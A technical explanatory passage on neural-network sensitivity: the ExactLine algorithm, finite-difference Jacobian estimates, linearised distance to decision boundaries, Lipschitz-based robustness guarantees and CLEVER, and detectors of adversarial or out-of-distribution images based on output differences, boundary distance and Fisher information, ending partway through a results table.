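The ExactLine algorithm, from Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), divides the straight line between two inputs into pieces on which a ReLU network keeps the same active units and is therefore linear. At each ReLU layer, it calculates where each coordinate entering the layer crosses zero, cuts the line there, and carries the pieces forward to the next layer. On the line from $A$ to $(2, -1)$ in the small network, $x_2$ reaches zero halfway along, so there are two pieces. The line from $A$ to $(1.76, 1.32)$ is a single piece.

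Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly around each input. Sotoudeh and Thakur used the algorithm to test this explanation. They drew lines from test images to adversarial copies made by Goodfellow's method, and from the same images to copies with random changes of the same size. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial copy would lie on one linear piece. But the lines crossed many pieces, usually more in the adversarial direction than in the random one. On one of their two image collections, the median ratio of the adversarial density of pieces to the random density was 1.36 for normally trained networks. The lower quartile was 0.99, so for roughly a quarter of the images the adversarial direction had no more pieces than the random one.

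The Jacobian could still predict the output well across many pieces if they all had nearly the same slope. To check this, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece along the adversarial line, weighting each piece by its length. The average relative error was above 250%, which they took as strong evidence that the Jacobian at an image describes its surroundings poorly, even within a small perturbation.

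However, this figure probably overstates the error in a predicted output difference, because the prediction for a move $\delta$ depends only on the gradient's component along $\delta$. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, found that the logit gap between the true class and the attacker's class changed at a nearly constant rate along much of the line from an image to its adversarial copy. They used different networks and a stronger, repeated attack, so the two results are not directly comparable. They are compatible, though, because the gradient can vary a great deal from piece to piece while its component in the attacker's direction stays fairly steady.

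The same change in input crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained to resist attacks than in normally trained ones. This agrees with the smaller remainders that Qin and colleagues found after training against stronger attacks, and suggests that the Jacobian's predictions are more reliable for such networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not settle whether the greater linearity causes the robustness or results from it.

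### Finite differences and the choice of step

One can also work in the opposite direction and use output differences to estimate the Jacobian. This is necessary when the network runs on someone else's server and returns only its outputs. For a direction $u$ of length 1 and a step $h$, the one-sided difference is

$$\frac{f(x + hu) - f(x)}{h} = Ju + \frac{h}{2} f''_u + \cdots$$

where $f''_u$ is the second derivative of $f$ in the direction $u$. The central difference uses a step each way:

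$$\frac{f(x + hu) - f(x - hu)}{2h} = Ju + \frac{h^2}{6} f'''_u + \cdots$$

In the central difference, the second-derivative terms cancel, so the error shrinks with the square of the step $h$. At $A$, in the direction $(-0.6, 0.8)$ from the earlier example, the true rate of change of $p_1$ is $-0.525$. With $h = 0.1$, the one-sided difference gives $-0.632$, an error of 20%, and the central difference gives $-0.533$, an error of 1.5%.

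Making the step as small as possible does not work, because computers round their results. Suppose each output carries a rounding error of up to $\eta$. Dividing by a small $h$ magnifies it, and the total error of a one-sided difference can reach

$$\frac{hM}{2} + \frac{2\eta}{h}$$

Curvature causes the first term and rounding causes the second. Their sum is smallest at $h = 2\sqrt{\eta / M}$. Networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, for which $\eta$ is around $10^{-7}$ when the outputs are probabilities. In the example $M$ is about 2, so the best step is about 0.0004 and gives an error of about 0.0009. For the central difference, the same reasoning gives a best step of 0.004, ten times as long, and an error of about 0.00004.

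The best step is much larger if a service rounds its outputs before returning them. With probabilities given to three decimal places, $\eta$ is 0.0005. The best one-sided step in the example is then 0.03, with a possible error of 12% of the true rate, and the best central step is 0.07, with a possible error of 2%. With a step much below 0.001, the service would usually return the same rounded probability twice, giving an estimated sensitivity of zero.

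These formulas assume a smooth output, which a ReLU network may not have. At $(2, 0.05)$ the logit $z_2$ rises by 4 per unit of $x_2$. A downward step of 0.1 switches off the second hidden unit halfway through, so the logit falls by only 0.2. The one-sided difference then gives a rate of 2, and the central difference gives 3. With a step shorter than 0.05, both give the correct rate of 4. In practice nobody knows in advance where the nearest switch is, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with a different step and check that the result is stable.

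### Random directions

Estimating the full Jacobian this way takes one extra run per input coordinate, or two with central differences. For an MNIST image that is 785 or 1,568 runs, compared with ten backward passes when one has access to the network itself. Estimating only the Frobenius norm takes far fewer runs if the steps are in random directions. The noise formula from the previous section still works for a small step $h$ if a measured difference replaces $J\delta$. The average of $\|f(x + hv) - f(x)\|^2 / h^2$ over random vectors $v$ then estimates the squared norm, provided the coordinates of $v$ are independent, with mean zero and variance 1.

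A single direction can give a very poor estimate. Suppose each coordinate of $v$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For the probability Jacobian at $A$, whose squared norm is 0.55, two of the four possible directions give an estimate of 0.02 and the other two give 1.08. With Gaussian directions and a logit Jacobian of rank $r$, the variance of one estimate divided by the square of the correct value lies between $2/r$ and 2. For a ten-class network of full rank, reducing the standard deviation to 10% of the correct value therefore requires averaging over between 20 and 200 directions, regardless of the number of pixels. The vector $v$ is long when there are many coordinates. On an MNIST image, $h = 0.01$ changes each pixel by only about 0.01, but the whole move has a length of about 0.28, and this length determines how much curvature affects the estimate.

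In *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, An, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the sensitivity of world models, which are networks that take in images of a scene and predict, in an internal code, how it will develop after a given series of actions. For each of four control tasks, such as pushing a block, they compared a model trained on ordinary images with one trained on images with added Gaussian noise. They estimated the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm both from finite differences and from Jacobian-vector products with random $\pm 1$ vectors. Both estimates were lower for the noise-trained model on every task, so the finding that noise training reduced local sensitivity did not depend on the method.

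They also measured output differences for noise with a standard deviation of 0.08, without relying on any linear approximation. They scaled these differences by the normal motion in each scene and took the 90th percentile over 100 scenes. With the strongest noise training, this figure fell to between 2% and 9% of its value for the ordinary model. Measured differences also have a guarantee that the Jacobian's prediction lacks. If $y$ is the correct output for both versions of an input, the triangle inequality gives

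$$\Big|\, \|f(x+\delta) - y\| - \|f(x) - y\| \,\Big| \le \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|$$

The perturbation cannot change the network's error by more than the output difference, however large $\delta$ is. Getting the same guarantee from $J\delta$ also requires a bound on the remainder.

But the inequality limits only the change in the error, so a network can be stable and consistently wrong. An and colleagues trained one model without the objective term that keeps the internal codes of different scenes apart. It gave almost the same code to every scene and had the smallest output differences of the four models compared. It succeeded at its task 33% of the time, compared with 96 to 99% for the other three.

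### Detectors built on output differences

Two detectors from 2018 and 2019 run a classifier on altered copies of each input and check whether the outputs change as expected. Both were tested on attacks from that period.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples using Neural Fingerprinting*, Dathathri, Zheng and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to respond to certain perturbations in a prearranged way. The defender draws $N$ small random perturbations $\Delta x^1, \dots, \Delta x^N$. For each perturbation $i$ and class $j$, the defender chooses a target $\Delta y^{i,j}$, the change that the perturbation should cause in the outputs for a normal input of that class. These outputs are the logits divided by their norm, $\varphi(x) = z(x)/\|z(x)\|$, because otherwise the network could meet the targets by making its weights larger. A typical target lowers the true class's entry by 0.75 and raises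 every other entry by 0.25. During training, an additional loss penalises the squared distance between the actual changes and the targets for the correct class.

To check a new input, the detector runs the network on it and on its $N$ perturbed copies. For each class it computes the average distance between the measured changes and that class's targets:

$$D_j(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| \varphi(x + \Delta x^i) - \varphi(x) - \Delta y^{i,j} \right\|$$

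The detector accepts the input if $D_j(x)$ is below a threshold for at least one class, and flags it otherwise. The score is therefore the smallest of the $D_j(x)$. The perturbations are the same for every class, so $N + 1$ runs are enough.

This scheme deliberately trains the network to react strongly to tiny changes around normal images, so high sensitivity is not suspicious. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Dathathri and colleagues used 30 perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 0.003, which makes a typical perturbation about 0.1 long. The typical target change in $\varphi(x)$ is about 1.06 long, although $\varphi(x)$ always has length 1. The detector flags inputs where the strong reaction is missing or has the wrong pattern.

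For a linear classifier with two classes, Dathathri and colleagues worked out exactly which inputs the method flags. Four fingerprints perpendicular to the decision boundary are enough to catch any input that is closer to the boundary, or farther from it, than all the training data on its side. They cannot catch an input that has moved parallel to the boundary, however far it is from the data. For deep networks, the evidence is only experimental. On CIFAR-10, the method's AUROC against five attacks by uninformed attackers was between 0.989 and 0.9996. A leading detector of the time, which estimates the local dimension of the data around an input, scored between 0.82 and 0.93. The classifier's accuracy was about 85%. A practical drawback is that the owner has to train the classifier with the fingerprints from the start.

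The test by Roth and colleagues works with an existing classifier. It adds random noise $\eta$ to the input and measures how the other classes' logits change relative to the logit of the predicted class $y$. For another class $k$, this change is

$$g_k(x, \eta) = \left[z_k(x+\eta) - z_y(x+\eta)\right] - \left[z_k(x) - z_y(x)\right]$$

The test averages $g_k$ over many noisy copies. It then subtracts the mean for that pair of classes on normal training images and divides by the standard deviation, because some pairs are easier to confuse than others. Each pair has its own threshold, set to give a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The test flags the input if the result for any class $k$ exceeds its threshold. The proposed correction is the class whose result exceeds its threshold by the most.

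The Jacobian at the input could not replace this test, because to first order $g_k(x, \eta)$ equals $(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y) \cdot \eta$, which averages to zero if the noise does. Any nonzero average therefore comes from the remainder. A positive average means that $z_k - z_y$ tends to bend upward around the input, so noise tends to favour class $k$ whatever its direction. In the small network, the logits are exactly linear around the adversarial point $(1.7, 1.4)$, so the effect of small noise averages out and the test would miss the attack.

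Roth and colleagues found that adding noise to real adversarial images tended to push the logits back towards the original class, as if each image lay in a narrow cone surrounded by that class. The shift was usually too small to change the label, so classifying a noisy copy would not have recovered the right answer. The adversarial images were on average slightly farther from the nearest decision boundary than the normal ones (0.37 compared with 0.27), so the test was not just detecting images close to a boundary.

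On three CIFAR-10 classifiers, the test detected between 93.8% and 99.1% of adversarial images, with false-alarm rates between 0.2% and 1.4%. On five ImageNet classifiers it detected at least 99.6%, with false-alarm rates between 0.3% and 1.9%.

The attack had reduced the best CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 96.2% to 2.6%. With correction, accuracy was 92.7% on the attacked images and 96.0% on normal ones. These corrected figures come from a refined version of the method, which feeds the standardised changes into a second, small classifier that Roth and colleagues trained on adversarial images. They also tested a different network with an attack that the small classifier had not seen. This attack searches for the smallest change to an image that fools the network. Accuracy was 77.9%, and the test detected 91.6% of the attacked images with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%.

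Such tests did worse against attackers who knew how they worked. Dathathri and colleagues developed an attack that fools their own detector when the attacker knows the fingerprints, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes later work that exposed flaws in the noise test.

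## Estimating the distance to the decision boundary from score gaps and gradients

How far an input must move to reach the decision boundary, where its label changes, depends on how far the leading logit is ahead and how fast a move can reduce that lead. Neither the logit margin nor a gradient is therefore enough on its own. Multiplying both logits of the small network by 10 raises the margin at $A = (2, 1)$ from 2 to 20, but the boundary stays on the line $3x_1 = 4x_2$, so $A$ is no farther from it. In the original network, the gradient of $z_1 - z_2$ is $(3, -4)$ wherever $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive, so the gradient alone can't be used to distinguish a point on the boundary from one far away.

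Dividing the margin by the length of its gradient solves both problems. At $A$ the ratio is $2/5 = 0.4$, and after the multiplication it is still $20/50 = 0.4$.

### Deriving the linearised distance

Let $a$ be the predicted class, $b$ a rival class, and $g_b = z_a - z_b$ the gap between their logits. The two classes tie where $g_b$ is zero. For a small move $\delta$,

$$g_b(x + \delta) \approx g_b(x) + \nabla g_b(x) \cdot \delta$$

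By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a move of length $\|\delta\|$ can lower the right-hand side by at most $\|\nabla g_b\|\,\|\delta\|$, and it achieves this only by going directly against the gradient. The shortest move that closes the gap therefore has length $g_b / \|\nabla g_b\|$. The linearised distance is the smallest of these lengths over all rival classes:

$$d_{\text{lin}}(x) = \min_{b \ne a} \frac{|z_a(x) - z_b(x)|}{\|\nabla (z_a - z_b)(x)\|}$$

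Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) gave this formula in *DeepFool*, which measures how small a change is enough to fool a classifier. The class with the nearest boundary is not always the one with the second-highest logit. If the logits are 10, 8 and 7, and the gradients of the two gaps have lengths 2 and 6, the estimated distances are 2/2 = 1 and 3/6 = 0.5, so the boundary with the third class is nearer. For an MNIST classifier, checking all nine other classes takes nine backward passes.

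The shortest move from $A$ to the boundary is $(-0.24, 0.32)$, as in the previous section, and the estimate is exact because the logits are linear along this move. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, call the estimated distance "linearized robustness" and say it can be used only when the network is linear plus a constant over a large enough region around the input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the method finds the nearest boundary point for a linear classifier but is not guaranteed to do so for a neural network.

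The formula should use logits, because the softmax distorts it badly. For two classes with a logit margin of $m$, putting probabilities in place of logits gives

$$\frac{p_1 - p_2}{\|\nabla(p_1 - p_2)\|} = \frac{\sinh m}{\|\nabla m\|}$$

The distance estimated from probabilities is 0.73 at $A$ instead of 0.4. At a margin of 10, it is about 1,100 times the linearised distance, because the probabilities are almost flat there. Someone who has only the probabilities can avoid this error by taking logarithms first, since $\log p_1 - \log p_2 = z_1 - z_2$.

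The distance also depends on how one measures the length of a move. The $p$-norm of $\delta$ is $\left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$. Setting $p = 2$ gives ordinary length and $p = 1$ gives the total change over all coordinates, while $p = \infty$ stands for the largest change to any one coordinate. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, says that

$$|\nabla g_b \cdot \delta| \le \|\nabla g_b\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

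The same derivation then gives a distance of $g_b / \|\nabla g_b\|_q$. The $q$-norm is called the dual of the $p$-norm. At $A$ the three usual choices give:

| Length of the move | Dual norm of the gradient $(3, -4)$ | Distance at $A$ | Shortest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary length ($p = 2$) | 5 | 0.4 | $(-0.24, 0.32)$ |
| Largest change ($p = \infty$) | $3 + 4 = 7$ | 0.286 | $(-0.286, 0.286)$ |
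| Total change ($p = 1$) | $\max(3, 4) = 4$ | 0.5 | $(0, 0.5)$ |

### A cruder bound from the whole Jacobian

The norm of the whole logit Jacobian also gives a distance, though a less accurate one. For any vectors $u$ and $v$, $\|u - v\|^2 \le 2\|u\|^2 + 2\|v\|^2$. Applying this to two rows of the Jacobian gives

$$\|\nabla z_a - \nabla z_b\|^2 \le 2\left(\|\nabla z_a\|^2 + \|\nabla z_b\|^2\right) \le 2\,\|J_z\|_F^2$$

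and so

$$d_{\text{lin}}(x) \ge \frac{\min_{b \ne a} |z_a - z_b|}{\sqrt{2}\,\|J_z\|_F}$$

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) proved this bound in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*. At $A$ the bound is $2 / (\sqrt{2} \times 5) = 0.283$, and the true distance is 0.4.

The bound gets worse as the number of classes grows. If $c$ logit gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the bound is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{c}$, which is about 3 for ten classes and 32 for a thousand. The bound can also change while the classifier's decisions stay the same. Adding $100x_1$ to both logits of the small network leaves every label and distance the same, but at $A$ the bound falls from 0.283 to about 0.01. The linearised distance is unaffected, because any term common to both logits cancels in the gap and its gradient.

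Jakubovitz and Giryes used the bound to justify a training penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. They measured how much the DeepFool method had to change test images, relative to the length of each image. For MNIST, the average rose from 21% without the penalty to 34% with it, while accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.4%. For CIFAR-10, the average rose from 1.2% to 3.4%. A penalty on the differences between logit gradients, which is closer to the linearised distance, gave 30% for MNIST and 2.1% for CIFAR-10. The Frobenius norm is the cruder quantity but worked better for training, though this does not show that it ranks individual inputs better.

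Liu and colleagues state a bound in the opposite direction, that the linearised distance is at most the squared Frobenius norm. This cannot hold in general, because dividing the small network's logits by 10 leaves the distance at 0.4 but reduces the squared norm at $A$ from 25 to 0.25.

### From an estimate to a guarantee

Both formulas use only the gradient at $x$, so they can be wrong if the gradient changes between $x$ and the boundary. At the point $B = (2, -0.1)$, the second hidden unit is inactive. The logits are $(6, 0)$ and the gradient of their gap is $(3, 0)$, so the linearised distance is 2. Once $x_2$ becomes positive, however, the second unit becomes active and $z_2$ starts to rise. The nearest boundary point is about $(1.23, 0.92)$, only 1.28 away. The cruder bound, 1.41, also exceeds the true distance, because it is a lower bound only on the linearised distance.

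Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, replaced the gradient at $x$ with a limit on the gradient throughout a neighbourhood. Their proof starts from an exact expression for the change in the gap:

$$g_b(x + \delta) - g_b(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla g_b(x + t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt$$

Let $L_b(R)$ be the largest value of $\|\nabla g_b\|$ at any point within a distance $R$ of $x$. If $\|\delta\| \le R$, every gradient in the integral has length at most $L_b(R)$, so the gap can shrink by at most $L_b(R)\,\|\delta\|$. No move shorter than

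$$\alpha = \min\left\{ \min_{b \ne a} \frac{z_a(x) - z_b(x)}{L_b(R)},\; R \right\}$$

can therefore change the label. The cap at $R$ is necessary because $L_b(R)$ limits the gradients only within that distance. One can choose any $R$ and keep the best result. A larger $R$ raises the cap but may also raise $L_b(R)$, by taking in steeper parts of the network. The guarantee holds for any $p$-norm if one measures gradients in the dual norm.

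$L_b(R)$ is a local Lipschitz constant of the logit gap. Hein and Andriushchenko's proof requires logits with continuous derivatives, which ReLU networks lack. Weng, Zhang and colleagues extended it to ReLU networks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018).

Any radius $R$ above 0.1 around $B$ includes points where the second unit is active, so the constant is 5 and the guarantee is $6/5 = 1.2$. The gradient is the same everywhere within 0.4 of $A$, and the guarantee there equals the true distance.

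| | $A = (2, 1)$ | $B = (2, -0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2 | 6 |
| Length of its gradient | 5 | 3 |
| Linearised distance | 0.4 | 2 |
| Bound from the Frobenius norm | 0.283 | 1.41 |
| Guarantee from the local Lipschitz constant | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| True distance | 0.4 | 1.28 |

For a real network, the hard part is finding $L_b(R)$. Any upper limit on it will do, although a loose one gives a weak guarantee. The simplest option is to multiply the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which gives a global constant that holds for all inputs. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that this is too pessimistic, because a good classifier is nearly flat over large regions and steep only between classes, and the steep parts determine the global constant. They calculated local limits only for networks with one hidden layer, because the computation grows rapidly with depth. In networks with 1,024 hidden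 units, the global constant gave guarantees that were on average between 13% and 69% as large as the local ones, depending on the dataset and the training method.

### Estimating the constant by sampling

For deeper networks there is in general no formula for the local constant, as the documentation of a software library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), notes. Weng and colleagues proposed estimating it with a method called CLEVER. For each rival class $b$, the method works as follows:

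1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance $R$ of the input, calculate $\|\nabla g_b\|$ at each, and keep the largest value.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a probability distribution with a finite upper end to the maxima, and use that end-point as the estimate of $L_b(R)$.
4. Divide the logit gap by the estimate, and cap the result at $R$.

The score for the input is the smallest result over all rivals. With ten classes, this takes about 4.6 million gradients per image.

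The third step is there because the largest of a finite number of samples usually falls short of the true maximum. A theorem about extreme values says that if the maxima of ever larger batches settle into a stable pattern after rescaling, the pattern belongs to one of three families of distributions. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end:

$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{u - y}{s}\right)^{k}\right\} \text{ for } y < u, \qquad G(y) = 1 \text{ for } y \ge u$$

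Here $G(y)$ is the probability that a maximum is at most $y$, $u$ is the end-point, $s$ sets the spread and $k$ the shape. If gradients in the neighbourhood cannot exceed some limit, $u$ is a natural estimate of that limit. Weng and colleagues ran a statistical test of the fit, which did not reject it for nearly all images. However, the test compares the curve with the sampled maxima, so it cannot confirm the end-point.

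The result is therefore only an estimate of a guarantee. The samples may miss the steepest part of the neighbourhood, and this risk is serious when the input has many coordinates. Suppose that an MNIST classifier, like the small network at $B$, is steeper only beyond a flat surface a quarter of the sampling radius from the input. About a third of random points would fall beyond that surface with two coordinates, but fewer than one in a trillion would with 784. The half-million samples for a rival class would almost certainly miss the steep part, and fitting a curve to them could not reveal it. An attacker who follows the gradient of the loss does not rely on random sampling to find it.

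Weng and colleagues checked their scores against adversarial images, since a true lower bound cannot exceed the distance to any adversarial image an attack finds. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the score exceeded this distance on 15 to 25% of images, depending on which class the attack targeted, though they report that the excess was fairly small. For two other ImageNet classifiers, this happened on at most 4% of images. When they measured distance by the largest change to any pixel value, they found no violations for any of the three. The score did worse on one digit classifier whose ReLU units had an upper limit. When the target was the least likely class, the average score was 3.31, but an attack found adversarial images at an average distance of 2.35.

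Gradient masking can also mislead CLEVER. In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), the same researchers proposed a way to handle one form of gradient masking and added a second-order version of the score for twice-differentiable classifiers.

### Proving that a boundary is near

An upper limit on the gradient shows that no boundary is closer than a certain distance, while a lower limit can show that a boundary must be nearby. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) used a lower limit this way in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, which studies convolutional networks with random weights. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The networks in the paper have a single output $H(x)$ whose sign determines the class, so $|H(x)|$ has the role of the logit margin.

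Their proof has three parts, each of which holds with high probability over the random weights. The output is small, with $|H(x)| \le m$ for some constant $m$. The gradient is not small, with $\|\nabla H(x)\| \ge C$. And the gradient barely changes nearby, differing by at most $C/3$ from its value at $x$ anywhere within a distance of $2m/C$. The gradient then has a length of at least $2C/3$ throughout that neighbourhood. Following it for a distance of $2m/C$ changes the output by at least

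$$\frac{2m}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4m}{3}$$

This is more than $m$, so in the right direction it reverses the sign.

The second part depends on the Jacobian. The gradient of the output is $J^\top w$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the convolutional layers and $w$ holds the random weights of the last layer. The main task is to show that $\|J\|_F$ is large. Daniely and Mehalel do this by following a random $\pm 1$ vector, of the kind also used to estimate a Jacobian's norm, through the layers and showing that it does not shrink too much.

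The resulting theorem covers any fixed input whose entries are between $-1$ and $1$. With a probability of at least 95%, a single step along the gradient changes the class, and the length of the step does not grow with the number $N$ of input values. If most entries are not close to zero, the input's length is proportional to $\sqrt{N}$, so the relative change is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, $1/\sqrt{N}$ is about 0.26%. The actual relative change is this figure times a network-dependent constant that the theorem does not specify.

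The proof covers only random weights, so it doesn't show that trained classifiers have the same weakness. It also requires a fixed number of layers, limits on the width of each layer relative to the one before, and a smooth activation function. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar argument would work for ReLU.

### Distance as a detection score

If suspect inputs tend to be close to a decision boundary, a detector can flag inputs whose distance to it is small. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, using a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a given amount. They ran the verifier with different amounts, halving the search range each time, to find the largest amount for which the proof succeeds. This amount is the input's robustness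 radius.

An exact verifier was too slow for the purpose. For a network of only 100 neurons, each question took 11 seconds on average, and each image needed about nine questions at the precision they chose. They therefore also used a faster verifier that sometimes fails to prove a true statement and so underestimates the radius. Except when it returned zero, its estimates for that network were between 44% and 100% of the exact radius.

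For a convolutional digit classifier with an accuracy of 98.6%, Liu and colleagues flagged every image with an approximate radius below 0.01. This caught 75% of the misclassified ordinary digits and 95% to 100% of the adversarial ones, depending on the attack, but also flagged 3% of correctly classified digits. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because they come from 100 images of each kind and Liu and colleagues report no separate set of images for choosing the threshold. Even if they are accurate, only about 26% of the alarms on ordinary digits would be correct, because errors are rare. CLEVER scores for the same images separated the groups less clearly.

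On CIFAR-10, the radius hardly distinguished correctly classified images from those altered by Goodfellow's method, although it still worked for two attacks that search for the smallest successful change. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's low accuracy of 74%. Another likely reason is that Goodfellow's method takes a step of fixed size, which can go well past the boundary. Liu and colleagues used steps of 0.05 and 0.1, but Weng and colleagues found that changes of about 0.02 per pixel were enough, on average, to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 0.29 for a digit classifier. The digit results fit this explanation. For the 100-neuron network, the average radius was 0.023 for correctly classified digits, 0.009 after successful steps of 0.1, 0.007 after steps of 0.05, and 0.002 or less after the two attacks that search for the smallest change.

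A small radius may therefore mean mainly that the attacker stopped just past the boundary. An attacker who knows about the detector can move the image further past it. Roth and colleagues also found that adversarial images are not always closer to a boundary than normal ones.

Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, avoided the costly calculations by measuring distance inside the network. Their detector, fDBD, works with the features $h$, the values that enter the last layer. The logits are a linear function of these features, so the gradient of $z_a - z_b$ with respect to $h$ is just the difference between two rows of weights, $w_a - w_b$. The distance to a tie with class $b$ is then

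$$D_b = \frac{z_a - z_b}{\|w_a - w_b\|}$$

This is exact for the nearest rival class. For the others, it is a lower bound on the distance to the region where class $b$ scores highest, since a third class may still score higher where $b$ ties with the predicted class. The denominators do not depend on the input, so the detector can calculate them in advance. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, processing an image took 0.53 milliseconds with or without calculating the distances, while finding them by repeated search took 992 milliseconds.

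Liu and Qin noticed that features far from the average training feature $\mu$ also tend to be far from the boundaries, for normal and out-of-distribution images alike. To correct for this, fDBD averages the distances over all $c - 1$ rivals and divides by the distance from $\mu$:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{c - 1} \sum_{b \ne a} \frac{D_b}{\|h - \mu\|}$$

The detector flags images with low values of $s$. The table compares it with two other detectors, one that uses the highest softmax probability and one that measures how far an image's features are from those of similar training images. The figures are averages over four collections of out-of-distribution images, and the detection rates are measured at a threshold that falsely flags 5% of normal images.

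| Detector | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, detection rate | ImageNet, AUROC | ImageNet, detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.901 | 39% | 0.820 | 33% |
| Distance to similar training images | 0.942 | 66% | 0.850 | 46% |
| fDBD | 0.942 | 69% | 0.893 | 49% |

fDBD is clearly better than the softmax baseline, but on ImageNet it still misses about half of the out-of-distribution images. It also doesn't win everywhere. On images of textures, the distance to similar ImageNet training images had an AUROC of 0.971 and fDBD had 0.921.

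Without the correction for distance from $\mu$, the average AUROC on ImageNet fell from 0.893 to 0.865. Distance from $\mu$ alone gave an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance.

An input can be far from the decision boundary in feature space but close to it in input space. If the earlier layers magnify a small change to the image by a factor of 100, a change of 0.05 can cover a feature distance of 5 and change the label. fDBD's scores are therefore a poor guide to how easily an attacker could change a label, though this may not matter for detecting unfamiliar images. Liu and Qin's detector did better at that task when it averaged the distances to the boundaries with all rival classes than when it used only the nearest few.

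## Sensitivity to the weights and the Fisher information

A network's output depends on its weights as well as its input, so we can also hold the input fixed and measure how the output responds when the weights change slightly. This sensitivity can differ greatly from the sensitivity to the input. At the point $A = (2, 1)$ of the small network, raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises $z_1$ by 0.3, because the last-layer weight on that path is 3. Raising that weight by 0.1 raises $z_1$ by 0.2, because the weight multiplies a hidden unit with a value of 2. At $(20, 10)$, the same change in $x_1$ still raises $z_1$ by 0.3, but the same change in the weight raises it by 2.

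Training adjusts the weights until small further changes hardly reduce the loss on the training data, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights tends to be small for familiar inputs. Weight-based detectors therefore treat a large gradient as a sign that an input may be unlike the training data.

### The Fisher information at one input

Let $\theta$ be a vector of all the network's weights, including the biases. The Fisher information matrix at an input $x$ is

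$$F(x) = \sum_y p_y(x)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_y(x)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_y(x)^\top$$

The sum weights each label by the probability that the network gives it, so the true label is not needed. The matrix shows how much the output probabilities change when the weights move. The usual measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i / q_i)$, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. For a small step $\varepsilon v$ in the weights,

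$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta + \varepsilon v}\right) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, v^\top F(x)\, v + O(\varepsilon^3)$$

Even a fairly small network has about a million weights, and its Fisher matrix then has $10^{12}$ entries. Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, therefore reduced the matrix to a single number in two ways. One is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the expected squared length of the gradient:

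$$\mathrm{tr}\,F(x) = \sum_y p_y \,\|\nabla_\theta \log p_y\|^2$$

Computing the trace takes one backward pass per class. The other measure is $v^\top F v$ for a single direction $v$. Martin and Elster chose $v$ to be the gradient of $\log p_y$ at the predicted label, which is the direction in which a training step would move the weights if that label were correct. They tried $v$ both at its original length and rescaled to length 1. To save computation, one can merge all the other classes into a single "not the predicted class". The trace and the rescaled version are then equal, because the gradients for the two remaining classes lie along the same line.

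For the last layer alone, the trace has a simple formula. With $h$ again standing for the features that enter this layer, $z = Wh$. From the derivative of the softmax, the gradient of $\log p_y$ with respect to $W$ is $(e_y - p)\,h^\top$, and its squared length is

$$\|h\|^2 \,\|e_y - p\|^2 = \|h\|^2 \left(1 - 2p_y + \sum_k p_k^2\right)$$

Averaging over labels replaces $2p_y$ with $2\sum_k p_k^2$, which leaves

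$$\mathrm{tr}\,F_W(x) = \|h\|^2 \left(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\right)$$

(If the layer has biases, $\|h\|^2$ becomes $\|h\|^2 + 1$.) At $A$ the first factor is 5 and the second is 0.21, so the trace is 1.05. The second factor measures uncertainty, and is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely.

The first layer of the small network contributes another 13.1 to the trace. Because the first weight matrix is the identity, this contribution is the expected squared length of the input gradient of $\log p_y$, which is 2.62 at $A$, multiplied by $\|x\|^2 = 5$. Sensitivity to the weights is therefore partly sensitivity to the input, scaled by the size of the input.

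### Adversarial examples and a map of the input

Martin and Elster tested the three scores on three sets of images. They altered the images with a ten-step version of Goodfellow's method, in which each step keeps some momentum from the previous ones. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack size was 0.1 for MNIST and 0.007 for the other two sets. One of those two, Fruits-360, contains photographs of fruit and vegetables in 116 classes.

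| Images | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | AUROC, trace | AUROC, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | 52.5% | 0.94 | 0.92 |
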